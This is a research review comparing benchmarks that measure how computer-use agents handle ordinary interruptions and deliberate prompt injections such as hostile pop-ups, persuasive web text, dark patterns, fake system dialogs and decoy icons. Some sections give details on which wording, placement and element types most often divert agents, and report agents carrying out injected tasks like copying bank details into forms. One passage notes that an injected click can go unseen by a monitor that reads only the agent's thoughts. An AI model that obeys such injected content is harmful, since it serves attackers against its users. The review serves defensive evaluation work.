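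AgentCPM and UI-TARS were trained specifically to operate interfaces, but they had the lowest robust success rates. Chen, Zhao and colleagues suggest that this training mainly taught them to perceive screens, while their planning still depended on the underlying model.

Results also varied by type of interruption. GPT-4o and Gemini had robust success rates of 100% with permission dialogs, although only about 14 of the 152 tasks included one. Network problems and resource warnings, such as low battery, accounted for more than 70% of the benchmark. UI-TARS and AgentCPM did best with app crashes and freezes.

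The option to close an interruption made the biggest difference. When an update prompt offered both "Install Now" and "Close", agents usually closed it and carried on. The researchers then removed "Close", so the agent had to go through the installation and then return to its task.

| Model | Robust success rate with an easy way out | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96% | 41% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 82% | 9% |

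Judging from the percentages, the two conditions used different sets of tasks, so some of the gap may come from the tasks. Even so, agents evidently handle a pop-up they can close much more easily than one that takes them somewhere else.

### Nine disturbances on a desktop

In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied nine common disturbances, none of them caused by an attacker, to the 369 desktop tasks of OSWorld. Some, such as pop-ups, subtitles and overlapping windows, obstructed the view. Others imitated an accidental click, a minimised app or a lost network connection.

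Pop-ups roughly halved the agents' average success rate across nine models, from 11% to 6%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best of these models in clean runs, fell from 24% to 10%. It sometimes clicked a pop-up even when the button it needed was fully visible. Changing the screen resolution lowered its success rate almost as much, to 12%, while subtitles lowered it only to 23%.

Agents also misunderstood changes they had not caused. In one run, an accidental click opened a menu while the agent was creating a file, and the agent turned its attention to the menu instead of continuing. In other cases, agents wrongly assumed that their last action had closed a window.

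Sun and colleagues propose adding an "onlooker" model to UI-TARS-1.5-7B. After each step, the onlooker describes in words what has changed on the screen, so that the acting model can tell the effects of its own actions from outside events. It also checks the computer before the task starts and can request a reset if something is wrong. The researchers trained the acting model further on 128 tasks from the benchmark, with disturbances present.

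The new agent completed 22% of tasks with pop-ups, compared with 10% for the original. With an unexpected login check, success rose from 10% to 20%, though much of that gain may come from the option of a reset. Gains on the other seven disturbances averaged 2.4 points, less than the 3.6-point gain without any disturbance. The improvement is therefore partly general competence, and some may come from familiarity with the training tasks.

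### Losing the goal after closing the interruption

An agent can dismiss a pop-up correctly and still fail by resuming at the wrong point, restarting the task, or stopping as if it had finished. Liu, Da and colleagues call this "goal memory drift". They say it happened in a "non-trivial fraction" of runs but give no rate.

They attribute these failures to the interruption because the same agents completed the same tasks in clean runs. But they ran each combination of task and disturbance only once, and even without an interruption, an agent can fail a task it completed before. Repeated clean runs would show how much of the drift the interruptions caused.

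Records of individual runs are more convincing because they show how an agent can go wrong. In a *D-GARA* run, an app crashed after GPT-4o had typed a search term. GPT-4o recognised the crash, reopened the app and returned to the search page. It then pressed the search button without retyping the term, although the box now contained a suggestion from the app. Chen, Zhao and colleagues think GPT-4o's action history misled it by showing that it had already entered the term.

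GPT-4o retained the user's goal but lost track of how much work remained. Reminding an agent of the user's request might not correct that mistake, because the agent also needs to check which of its earlier steps are still valid.

### Where the extra steps come from

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares clean and disturbed runs step by step. Its benchmark has 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks, with disturbances ranging from cookie banners to incoming calls. Seven agents, six running on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8, each attempted every task three times in each condition, with a limit of ten steps. A task counted as completed if any attempt succeeded.

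All seven agents did worse with disturbances. The best, Self-Operating Computer, saw its success rate fall from 86% to 71%. On phones, Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent each completed 40% of tasks in clean conditions, but 26% and 9% respectively with disturbances. Success fell to zero both on tasks with incoming calls and on tasks with banner notifications.

Counting the best of three attempts probably makes the decline look smaller. If an agent's chance of completing a task in one attempt falls from 80% to 60%, its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts falls only from 99% to 94%.

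To compare the runs themselves, Wu and colleagues calculate an Action Difference Rate:

$$\text{ADR} = \frac{S + D + I}{N_{\text{clean}}}$$

A language model lines up the two runs by comparing the actions and the screens before and after them. $S$ is the number of clean-run steps that the disturbed run replaces with different ones, $D$ is the number it leaves out, and $I$ is the number of extra steps it adds. The sum of the three is divided by the length of the clean run.

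In an invented example, a user wants an agent to add the cheapest kettle in an online shop to the basket. A promotional box appears after the agent has sorted the results.

| Step | Clean run | Run with a promotional box | Reason for the extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Types "kettle" | Types "kettle" | – |
| 2 | Presses search | Presses search | – |
| 3 | Sorts by price | Sorts by price | – |
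| 4 | Opens the first result | Tries to close the box but misses | Handling the box |
| 5 | Adds it to the basket | Tries again and opens the offer | Handling the box |
| 6 | – | Goes back, but the results are no longer sorted | Recovering the page |
| 7 | – | Sorts by price again | Repeating work |
| 8 | – | Opens the first result | – |
| 9 | – | Adds it to the basket | – |

The box added four steps: two to handle it, one to get back and one to repeat the sort. The second run also includes all five steps from the clean run, so the rate is 4/5, or 0.8. If the agent had missed the box two more times, it would have needed 11 steps and failed at the ten-step limit.

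A premature stop can produce the same score. If the agent types "kettle" and then declares the task complete, four steps from the clean run are missing and the rate is again 0.8. The rate measures how much two runs differ, but not whether the agent was delayed or stopped early. Self-Operating Computer had the highest average rate (1.34) and completed the most tasks under disturbance, while AppAgent had the lowest (0.79) and completed the fewest.

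Even when both runs succeeded, the average rate was 0.81. Boxes with a small close button changed successful runs the most, at a rate of 1.60. These figures are hard to interpret without the same rate for two clean runs, because agents often take different routes to the same result.

### How the damage compares with attacks

The range of losses from ordinary interruptions overlaps with the range from deliberate attacks.

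| Test | What appeared | Agent | Success without → with | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zhao and colleagues | Ordinary interruptions | GPT-4o | 69% → 61% | 12% |
| Wu and colleagues | Mixed disturbances | Self-Operating Computer, GPT-5.5 | 86% → 71% | 17% |
| Liu, Da and colleagues | Ordinary interruptions | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 61% → 35% | 43% |
| Sun and colleagues | Ordinary pop-ups | Average of nine models | 11% → 6% | 49% |
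| Zhang and colleagues, websites | Hostile pop-ups | Average of five models | 53% → 46% | 14% |
| Hashmi and colleagues | Hostile notices | Untrained Qwen3.5-4B | 75% → 48% | 36% |
| Zhang and colleagues, desktop | Hostile pop-ups | Average of five models | About 25% → 5% | 81% |

These numbers do not show that attacks and accidents are equally harmful. The 2024 pop-up returned at every step, while an agent could usually close a phone dialog for good. The step limit was 10 in *RealGUINoise* and 20 times the length of a human run in *AndroidReality*, so the same delay could cause failure in the first but not the second. The *AgentHijack* paper gives its step limit as both 10 and 15.

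The choice of tasks matters too. Zhang and colleagues used 50 easy desktop tasks, while Sun and colleagues used all 369 OSWorld tasks. Sun's agents failed most of those tasks even without any disturbance, so there were few successes that a disturbance could turn into failures.

Some of the "ordinary" disturbances in *RealGUINoise* are deceptive, such as fake search bars and misleading video thumbnails, and some disturbances lead to a page with a notice that the agent has been hijacked. These designs could increase the reported effect of ordinary noise.

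Success rates also don't measure the attacker's goal. An advert and a forged dialog might each make an agent fail 30% of its tasks, but only the dialog is designed to obtain a password. A fair comparison would place the same box in the same position on the same tasks and change only its wording, as Ma and colleagues did on a very small scale in 2024.

### Security problem or lack of competence?

If ordinary interruptions cause much of the damage, the weakness may be a lack of competence rather than a security problem. Liu, Da and colleagues similarly argue that agents fail in real use, even at tasks they can do, because they have never learned to handle variation. Their results fit that view, since agents also fail when someone rotates the screen, a change that gives them no message to believe or obey.

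Liu, Da and colleagues gave GUI-Owl-7B a self-check before each action, which reduced its failed tasks from 60 to 50 with disturbances and from 44 to 35 without them. Because the self-check helped about as much without disturbances, it probably corrects a general weakness. The onlooker agent's results suggest the same, except for its larger gains on pop-ups and login checks.

A lack of competence does not fully explain why agents are diverted, however. GPT-4o could recognise and close an ordinary pop-up, but it often accepted one whose button an attacker had reworded. Ma and colleagues found that agents often overlooked the surrounding text that explained what the button did. Overlooking that text is also a failure of competence, but it appeared mainly when an attacker exploited it.

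An attacker can choose the disturbance that works best, whereas a user meets whatever happens to appear. If $S(c)$ is an agent's success rate under disturbance $c$, ordinary use depends on an average and an attack on the minimum:

$$R_{\text{ordinary}} = \mathbb{E}_c[S(c)], \qquad R_{\text{attack}} = \min_c S(c)$$

UI-TARS-1.5-7B averaged 18% across the nine disturbances, with a low of 10%. A real attacker could do more damage by choosing a different disturbance for each task or writing a new one. Better average performance doesn't guarantee much protection from attack, because one remaining weakness may be enough.

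Sun and colleagues also separate robustness to common disturbances from robustness to adversaries, but they define adversarial robustness by whether an agent will carry out high-risk tasks. That definition leaves out attention-hijacking injections, in which the user's task is harmless and the danger comes from content on the screen.

Ordinary disturbances can also lead an agent to do something unsafe, even when no attacker has targeted it. In *RealGUINoise*, the share of runs without an unsafe action or result fell from 99% to 79% for Claude Computer Use and from 100% to 54% for AppAgent. The consequences were simulated, and the deceptive elements may account for some of them.

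## Which messages and placements are most likely to divert an agent?

Agents are most likely to follow a message that seems relevant to the user's task and appears where they are looking for information. The style of persuasion matters less. In tests on cloned websites, agents clicked in 18 to 32% of runs, depending on the style. In a smaller experiment on one of those sites, moving the message from a random post to the profile section that the agent needed raised the click rate from 4% to 52%. Differences between models are harder to establish because the same model can do well on one benchmark and badly on another.

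### Persuasive messages on cloned websites

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, compared 35 messages on working copies of Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork. Agents had three tasks on each site, such as reporting the details of a calendar event. Pairing all 18 tasks with all 35 messages gave 630 runs per model. The paper first appeared online in December 2025 and later at the machine learning conference ICML 2026.

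The attacker can change only text that ordinary users can write, such as a profile, an email or the location field of a calendar event. Each message combines one of seven principles of persuasion with one of five methods for manipulating language models, and includes a button or a link. In one example, the attacker fills the location field with a fake administrative policy requiring the reader to accept terms before viewing the event.

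The attack counts as successful if the agent clicks the button or link, so the results are task-level attack success rates. The click takes the agent to an outside website, but the researchers did not measure what it did there. The agents read each page as an accessibility tree. Korgul and colleagues also tried screenshots and page code, and found very small differences.

| Model | Tasks completed without a message | Runs in which the agent clicked |
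|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

The agents clicked in 948 of 3,780 runs, or 25%. The researchers ran the full set only once, but when they ran a sample of 120 tasks three times, the attack success rates differed by less than three points. The clean success rates are less precise. Judging by the percentages, they come from one run of each of the 18 tasks, so a single task changes the rate by almost six points.

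In 639 runs (17%), the agent encountered the message and then used up all 35 steps. Korgul and colleagues interpret these runs as loops. Some may be unrelated to persuasion, especially in models that complete few tasks anyway. In the calendar example, the user asks for the room number and the message fills the location field, so an agent that ignored the message could have kept looking for a number that wasn't there. The number of runs without the message that reached the limit would give a baseline.

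### Persuasion and urgency

The seven principles come from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. Korgul and colleagues report how many successful attacks used each one. Each principle appeared in 540 runs, so dividing its count by 540 gives its success rate.

| Principle | What the message appeals to | Runs in which the agent clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Social proof | What other people have done | 32% |
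| Consistency | Earlier commitments | 31% |
| Reciprocity | Returning a favour | 25% |
| Scarcity | Limited time or supply | 24% |
| Authority | An official source | 24% |
| Liking | Friendliness | 21% |
| Unity | A shared identity | 18% |

Urgency, which falls under scarcity, was no more effective than average. The most effective principle varied by model. GPT-5 was most vulnerable to social proof and consistency, DeepSeek-R1 to authority, and Gemini 2.5 Flash to reciprocity. Since only five messages represent each principle, part of the difference between 18% and 32% could come from how well the researchers wrote them.

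*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested "dark patterns", which website designers use to persuade people. Examples include countdown timers, fake activity notices and extra items already in the shopping basket. The benchmark has 600 generated tasks and 100 from real websites, with a limit of 15 steps. Each generated task has a control page without the dark pattern.

The control pages provide strong evidence that the dark patterns caused the change in the agents' behavior. On those pages, which had no dark patterns, the six agents completed 99 to 100% of tasks and never ended up with the outcome the designer wanted. When dark patterns were present, the agents completed only 20 to 37% of tasks, and the dark pattern worked in 60 to 79% of runs. Dark patterns worked in 55 to 71% of runs on the real websites, which have no control versions.

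| Type of dark pattern | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction, such as a difficult cancellation | 96% | 92% | 44% |
| Social proof | 89% | 94% | 18% |
| Urgency | 77% | 50% | 23% |
| Forced action, such as an unnecessary sign-up | 65% | 46% | 34% |
| Sneaking, such as items added to the basket | 63% | 86% | 55% |
| Misdirection, such as a trick question | 51% | 47% | 23% |

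Urgency worked far more often on these agents than on people, but social proof worked even better on all six agents, as it did in the test by Korgul and colleagues. This agreement is useful because the two studies differ in almost every other way. One tested text planted by an attacker on agents that read an accessibility tree, and the other tested page designs on agents that worked from screenshots.

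A third study, *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026), found almost the opposite. It added dark patterns to 55 live shopping and service websites and tested five agents and 29 people. Agents and people both avoided fake social proof more than 85% of the time, but avoided preselected options, confusing wording and hidden information less than half the time.

The choice of models is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 appeared in both studies. Differences in what the designs promoted may explain more of it. Guo and colleagues give an example of social proof in which a line about other customers accompanies a free trial offer, with a "No, thanks" button beside it. An agent buying something else can decline the offer without deciding whether the claim is true. Cuvin and colleagues included tasks such as buying the best air fryer, where a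 claim that a product is popular seems to help answer the user's question. If that explanation is right, social proof works mainly when it bears on a choice the user has left to the agent.

### Text that reads like an instruction

In the study by Korgul and colleagues, the bluntest instruction was the least effective. Each manipulation method appeared in 756 runs.

| Method | Runs in which the agent clicked |
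|---|---|
| A fixed ending designed to make the model comply | 31% |
| A sequence of reasoning steps that includes the click | 30% |
| Repeated examples of the wanted behaviour | 30% |
| Role-play or a story | 20% |
| An order to ignore earlier instructions | 15% |

Developers have known for years about messages that tell a model to ignore earlier instructions, so models have probably had more training against them. A list of steps can pass for ordinary guidance on how to use a page. Each method has only seven messages, so the same caution applies here as to the principles of persuasion.

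An agent that clicks a button might still refuse to do anything harmful. *VPI-BENCH* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested complete malicious tasks, such as finding a file with the user's bank details and copying them into a form. The benchmark has 306 cases on imitations of five platforms. The instruction appears in a pop-up on Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, and in a message on Messenger and email. The attacker does not know the user's request. Saban later used pop-ups from the benchmark to test newer models.

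Three language models read the record of each run and decided by majority vote whether the agent had attempted the malicious task and whether it had completed it. Each cell below gives the attempted rate, then the completed rate. Unlike "browser" agents, "computer" agents can access files and the command line.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer | 6%; 4% | 18%; 12% | 1%; 0% | 54%; 51% | 46%; 45% |
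| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer | 48%; 32% | 59%; 37% | 19%; 17% | 59%; 46% | 38%; 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser | 100%; 100% | 100%; 98% | 100%; 96% | 23%; 17% | 42%; 37% |
| GPT-4o, browser | 100%; 88% | 100%; 84% | 95%; 49% | 67%; 60% | 45%; 40% |
| GPT-5, browser | 100%; 96% | 100%; 84% | 100%; 96% | 80%; 77% | 57%; 50% |

Agents attempt the malicious task more often than they complete it, mostly because they aren't capable enough to finish. On BBC News, GPT-4o attempted the task in 95% of runs but completed it in 49%. The attacks also diverted UI-TARS, but it was not capable enough to complete them. A more capable model that followed the injected instructions as often would do more damage.

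An incomplete attempt can also do harm. An agent told to upload a file and then delete it gives the attacker the file even if it stops after the upload. The attempted rate is a better guide to how easily a message diverts the agent, while the completed rate is a better guide to what the attacker achieves.

The browser agents' rates near 100% are probably partly due to the design of the pages. Cao and colleagues built the shopping and news pages from screenshots of real websites and returned the agent to the actual website after it interacted with the pop-up. The pop-up may have been the only way to continue, as in the 2026 pop-up test by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues. The Messenger and email pages worked more like the real applications, so an agent could do its job without obeying the message. On those pages, the browser agents' attempted rates ranged from 23 to 87%.

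The two Claude 3.7 Sonnet rows also don't allow a fair comparison of agent types, because the computer and browser agents faced different cases and the computer agent had extra protection from Anthropic. Only 23 of the 306 cases used Messenger, so the Messenger rates are the least certain.

### Relevance to the user's task

The best test of relevance involves terminal agents, which type commands and read text instead of looking at a screen, so the results apply to multimodal agents only by analogy. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, started from 89 programming and system administration tasks. They removed a necessary detail from each user request and put it, together with an unrelated instruction, in a file or other output the agent would normally read. An agent that ignored everything it found could not complete the task.

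In one task, the user wants to recover missing database records. A useful note explains that the database's log is corrupted and that there should be 11 records. An unrelated instruction beside it says to save the operating system's kernel version to a file. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all used the note. Claude ignored the instruction because it had not come from the user. GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed it, and Gemini planned to do so before continuing with the user's task.

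The researchers define an agent's resistance as

$$R = 1 - \Pr(\text{agent follows the instruction} \mid \text{instruction appeared in its context})$$

Runs in which the agent never came across the instruction do not count.

They then varied how closely the unrelated instruction matched the task, although the user needed none of the requested actions. MiniMax-M2.7, an open-weight model, resisted 88% of instructions that had no connection with the task, 68% of those that matched only the surrounding files, and 50% of those that resembled part of the task itself. Qwen-3.6-35B showed the same trend.

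Agents also followed an unrelated instruction 9 to 19 percentage points more often when it appeared beside a detail they needed than when it appeared alone. An attacker can get the same benefit on a real website by placing the instruction on an otherwise helpful page, such as a product page with genuine specifications.

Cao and colleagues found an even larger effect with a browser agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It attempted the malicious task in 97% of runs when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in 17% when the user asked it to summarise them. Its overall attempted rate for email, 57%, is the average of these two results. The malicious instruction fits better with replying, since an agent that is already writing and sending messages has less reason to question a request to send another. Judging by the percentages, the comparison is based on only about ten cases of each kind, each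 run three times.

The benchmark's BBC News results are less convincing evidence that relevance matters. The computer agents rarely obeyed pop-ups there, which Cao and colleagues attribute partly to the user's request for a news summary, which doesn't require access to personal files. But the browser agents attempted the malicious task in 95 to 100% of their BBC runs.

An attacker can make a message more relevant by changing a few words. Korgul and colleagues rewrote up to 20% of each message in two tasks, for example replacing a general reference to "content" with a reference to the meeting. Clicks rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 runs in the calendar task, and from 14 to 35 in the food delivery task. GPT-5 accounted for only one of the additional clicks.

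Before the change, agents clicked in only 3% and 7% of runs on these two tasks, well below the 25% average, although the paper describes them as the most vulnerable. An attack that already worked would have had much less room to improve, so the fivefold increase in the calendar task probably isn't typical. The direction of the effect agrees with the 2024 pop-up study, in which a headline containing the user's exact request worked much better than one containing a guess.

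### The place where the message appears

In a separate experiment on the LinkedIn copy, Korgul and colleagues put messages in four places. The user asked whether a job candidate could work in the EU. One version of the request directed the agent to the "About" section of the candidate's profile, and the other mentioned only the profile. The table gives the share of runs in which agents clicked, averaged over the three open-weight models.

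| Place of the message | User mentions the About section | User mentions only the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Random post in the feed | 1% | 4% |
| Candidate's post in the feed | 7% | 9% |
| Recommendations on the profile | 20% | 29% |
| About section | 59% | 52% |

Exposure is unlikely to explain all of this. The user told the agent to reach the profile by clicking the candidate's name in the feed, so the agent probably had at least some of the feed's posts in its input. Yet it clicked far more often when the message was in the section that should have contained the answer. Much of the effect of placement may therefore come from relevance.

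Whether an attack used a button or a link also made a large difference. Of the 948 successful attacks in the main experiment, 735 used a button and 213 a link. The researchers alternated buttons and links between groups of tasks, so differences between the tasks could explain some of that gap. To check, they ran one email task with 35 messages, testing each message with a button and with a link.

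| Model | Clicked the button | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46% | 6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46% | 6% |

The agents read the accessibility tree, so the button's colour and size could not have influenced them. Describing the element as a button may have been enough to influence them, perhaps because buttons usually belong to the site's own controls while links often lead elsewhere. The study did not test that explanation.

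Fake system dialogs can imitate a more trustworthy source than a web page. In *MMA-SafetyBench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) inserted fake pop-ups into web tasks, system dialogs into desktop tasks and Android-style alerts into phone tasks. They chose when to insert them based on how the task normally unfolds, then gave the model the altered screenshot. They counted an attack as successful if the model's predicted click fell on the malicious button, but did not execute the click.

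| Model | Web pop-ups | Desktop dialogs | Phone alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% | 75% | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 31% | 43% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 74% | 33% |
| GLM-4.6V | 55% | 85% | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 22% | 14% | 30% |
| Average of all nine models | 43% | 64% | 51% |

Desktop dialogs worked better than phone alerts against seven of the nine models. The tasks and the requested actions also differed, so this does not prove that agents trust desktop systems more. The 209 desktop cases came from only 42 tasks, so a few tasks could have a large influence on the result.

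Some of the agents' prompts told them to handle dialogs on their own, which could have encouraged them to comply. When Wang and colleagues removed this instruction and told the agents to treat screen content as evidence rather than as higher-priority instructions, GPT-5's rate for desktop dialogs fell only from 75% to 67%.

The click rate also leaves out some diversions, so a model can seem resistant to a dialog just because it clicks inaccurately. Claude 4.5 Sonnet clicked the malicious button in 43% of desktop cases, but in another 36% it accepted the attacker's goal, abandoned the user's task or gave unusable output without clicking the button.

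In *ANGLER*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built REEF, an environment of nine imitation websites for travel, shopping, messaging and similar uses, to compare placements on the same sites. The attacker can put a message in ordinary page content, a pop-up overlay, a distraction element or an advertising slot. A fifth type of attack adds text to the user's own request, which someone who can only write on a web page could not do.

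An attacker can first use a button or link to try to draw the agent to another page, then use a second message there to try to get it to carry out the attacker's goal. REEF records the first click separately from the final result, so a tester can see whether an advertisement failed because the agent ignored it or because the agent clicked it and then refused to continue. Programs check the website's data at the end and can detect whether the agent reversed a harmful change.

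Across eight agents, attacks succeeded in 15% of runs when the attacker did not learn from earlier attempts and in 20% when it did. Under the learning attacker, the agents' success rate on the user's tasks fell from 62% to 44%. These rates combine all five types of attack, so they do not show whether an overlay works better than an advertisement. The learning attacker could change both the placement and the wording, so it is also unclear which change led to its five-percentage-point gain.

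The timing of the malicious message had no consistent effect. Cao and colleagues put it either on the first screen the agent saw, for example as the first email in the inbox, or on a later screen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable to late messages, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to early ones.

For terminal agents, the type of text mattered less than whether the model could read it. Mavali and colleagues found that agents followed unrelated instructions in 53% of cases when the instructions were in code comments, 66% when they were in command output and 73% when they were in data files. The rate was only 11% for media and other binary files, probably because the models could not read those instructions reliably.

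### Do stronger models resist better?

Several of these studies tested GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Its results show how much the answer depends on the test.

| Study | What GPT-5 encountered | How often it was diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Korgul and colleagues | Persuasive text with a button or link | 13% clicked |
| Wang and colleagues | Fake desktop dialogs | 75% chose the malicious button |
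| Cuvin and colleagues | Dark patterns on generated pages | 71% reached the designer's outcome |
| Cao and colleagues | Instructions in emails | 57% attempted, 50% completed |
| Cao and colleagues | Instructions in pop-ups on the Amazon copy | 100% attempted, 96% completed |

In the first study, GPT-5 was both the most capable model and the most resistant. But in the desktop tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 was five times as likely to choose the malicious button as Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a much smaller model. Wang and colleagues replaced a single screen at a moment that suited the attack, while Korgul and colleagues gave their agents a whole run in which they could read the message and carry on. This difference may explain some of the gap between 13% and 75%.

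Cuvin and colleagues argue that greater capability makes agents more vulnerable. Across four sizes of Qwen-2.5-VL, the share of runs in which a dark pattern worked rose from 39% with 3 billion parameters (the model's adjustable values) to 74% with 72 billion. Raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning limit from 256 to 16,384 tokens (small pieces of text) had a similar effect, increasing the share from 38% to 71%. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3 made no clear difference.

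One pair of runs suggests how longer reasoning could hurt. The user wanted the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged visitors to buy a particular one before it disappeared. With the shorter reasoning limit, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as marketing and chose another fryer. With the longer limit, it also closed the pop-up but later recalled the promotion as a possible sign of quality and bought the promoted fryer.

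However, a weak agent may avoid a dark pattern only because it fails before reaching it. The smallest Qwen model completed the user's task in 12% of runs and triggered the dark pattern in 39%, so about half of its runs did neither. The largest model completed the task in 39% of runs, more than three times the smallest model's rate, while the dark patterns' success rate nearly doubled. Gemini's results could have the same explanation, since at least 46% of its runs with little reasoning did neither. Each version's success rate on the control pages would show how much of the apparent resistance was incompetence.

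In the study by Korgul and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick clicked in 17% of runs, fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it completed only 22% of tasks without interference, so its low click rate, too, may reflect limited ability rather than resistance to injections.

Models also share many of their weaknesses. Of the 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5, 72 (90%) also worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those 72 made up only 56% of the 128 attacks that worked on Claude. If the models' weaknesses had been unrelated, only about 16 attacks would have worked on both. An attacker could therefore develop a message against a resistant model and expect it to work on weaker ones.

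Comparing GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 gives the clearest evidence that capability does not determine resistance. Mavali and colleagues found that the two models completed 73% and 70% of the original terminal tasks, respectively, but GPT-5.5 resisted only 27% of the unrelated instructions it encountered, while Claude resisted 94%. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 53% of the original tasks and resisted 12% of the unrelated instructions, while Qwen-3.6-35B completed 31% and resisted 52%.

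Claude resisted diversion while still using information from its surroundings. Among tasks that each model could complete with full instructions, Claude succeeded in 77% of runs after seeing the necessary detail in a file, compared with 85% for GPT-5.5. Since the two models are about equally capable, the large gap in resistance probably comes from how their developers trained them to treat instructions that the user did not give.

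## What goes wrong inside the agent?

An injection can divert an agent during planning, when the agent adopts the injected request as its next goal, or at the click, when the agent is still pursuing the user's goal but picks the wrong spot on the screen. Researchers studying the internal processing behind both failures have looked mainly at attention weights. Changing these weights can change what a model does, but a map of them is a poor guide to what caused its behavior. In the main study of attention under pop-ups, the layers where attention differed most between right and wrong answers were the wrong ones to adjust.

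### What agents wrote before they clicked

The agents in the 2024 pop-up study clicked the pop-ups in most steps and wrote a short thought before each action. For each type of agent, Zhang and colleagues read 50 thoughts from successful OSWorld attacks and noted which parts of the pop-up the agent mentioned.

| Part of the pop-up | Screenshot agents | Set-of-mark agents |
|---|---|---|
| Headline restating the request | 2% | 62% |
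| Position or tag to click | 88% | 90% |
| OK button | 52% | 6% |

Set-of-mark agents also received the headline as text in the accessibility tree, which probably explains why they mentioned it so often. Without a pop-up, the agents thought in more general terms and considered a wider range of actions. When a pop-up appeared, their plans changed. Their thoughts became specific, and they clicked without their usual reasoning.

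The thoughts leave out some of what influenced the agents. Screenshot agents almost never mentioned the headline, yet they clicked far less often when it was based only on a guess at the user's request. A mention of the position or tag is weak evidence that it persuaded the agent, because an agent has to name one to click anything. The researchers also annotated thoughts only from successful attacks, so these can't be compared with thoughts from failed ones.

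In one case, the agent planned the right action but clicked in the wrong place. The user wanted the status of flights from New York to Columbus, and the agent decided to click the "From" field on an airline's website, as it did without a pop-up. Its thought never mentioned the pop-up, but the coordinates it then produced followed the pop-up's instruction. A monitor that reads only the agent's thoughts would have found nothing suspicious.

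Zhang and colleagues found several such cases but give no rate. The screenshot agent mentioned the position in 88% of its thoughts, so at most 6 of the 50 thoughts ignored the pop-up completely. Some of those clicks may have been accidents, because the screenshot agent occasionally clicked a blank box too.

The agent was most likely to stick to its plan when it already knew what to do. If the user asked for the terminal and a terminal window was open, the agent usually typed the command and ignored the pop-up. Attacks also failed when the agent had concluded from its history that the task was finished or impossible. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents stay on task when the screen shows something they are more confident about than the pop-up.

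### Icons that move the click

Yang et al. moved agents' clicks away from the correct target without giving the agents any command. They started with 885 screenshots from phones, desktops and websites, each with an instruction for one click. Two open models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GUI-Owl-7B, had clicked correctly on all of them. A language model was then given each screenshot with the correct target marked, and it proposed icons that might confuse an agent. A program found the closest matches in a large collection of real icons and pasted them onto the screenshot.

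Two limits kept the test from becoming trivial. First, the area shared by an icon and the target, divided by the total area they covered together, had to stay below 0.1, so an icon the same size as the target could cover at most 18% of it. Second, the similarity score between the two images had to stay below 0.6 so that the icon was not simply a copy of the target.

The search ran for up to five rounds of three attempts, with up to three new icons per attempt. The most promising screenshot from each round became the starting point for the next. The table shows how often six of the 19 models missed the target, counting only screenshots the model had answered correctly before the change. The chosen icons were optimised against UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

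| Model | Chosen icons | Random icons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25% | 5% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 29% | 8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 33% | 8% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 52% | 23% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 56% | 29% |

Each figure is the share of screenshots on which at least one attempt worked. After the first round of three attempts, the rate for Claude was only 7%. The comparison with random icons is approximate, because the random figures are for up to 15 icons in total across all attempts, while the directed search could place up to 45.

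A better-matched control used the same number of attempts and kept the language model's choice of icons, but placed them at random. UI-TARS-1.5-7B then missed in 27% of cases instead of 33%, so most of the effect didn't depend on careful placement.

The locations of the misplaced clicks are more informative. Claude clicked one of the planted icons on 15% of the screenshots, and UI-TARS did so on 24%. Yang et al. also continued the search after the first success. In these later attempts, UI-TARS missed the target 58% of the time whether the icons were chosen or random, but it clicked a planted icon 23% of the time with chosen icons and less than 1% with random ones.

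Yang et al. conclude that the chosen icons cause the wrong click, but that the effect of random icons is only "correlational". The first claim is well supported, but "correlational" is a strange word for the second, since adding random icons is also an intervention. Random icons may also cause errors, but without drawing the click to themselves. Running the unaltered screenshots 15 times would show how many misses happen by chance. The later attempts also aren't fully independent, because successful icons can stay on the screenshot.

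Larger general-purpose models resisted the attack better. In the Qwen3-VL family, the miss rate fell from 39% with 2 billion parameters to 25% with 32 billion. Size helped less reliably among models trained specifically to operate interfaces, and OpenCUA's miss rate rose from 52% to 56% between its 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions. Yang et al. suspect that specialised training teaches models to rely on local cues such as an icon's shape, which look-alikes exploit.

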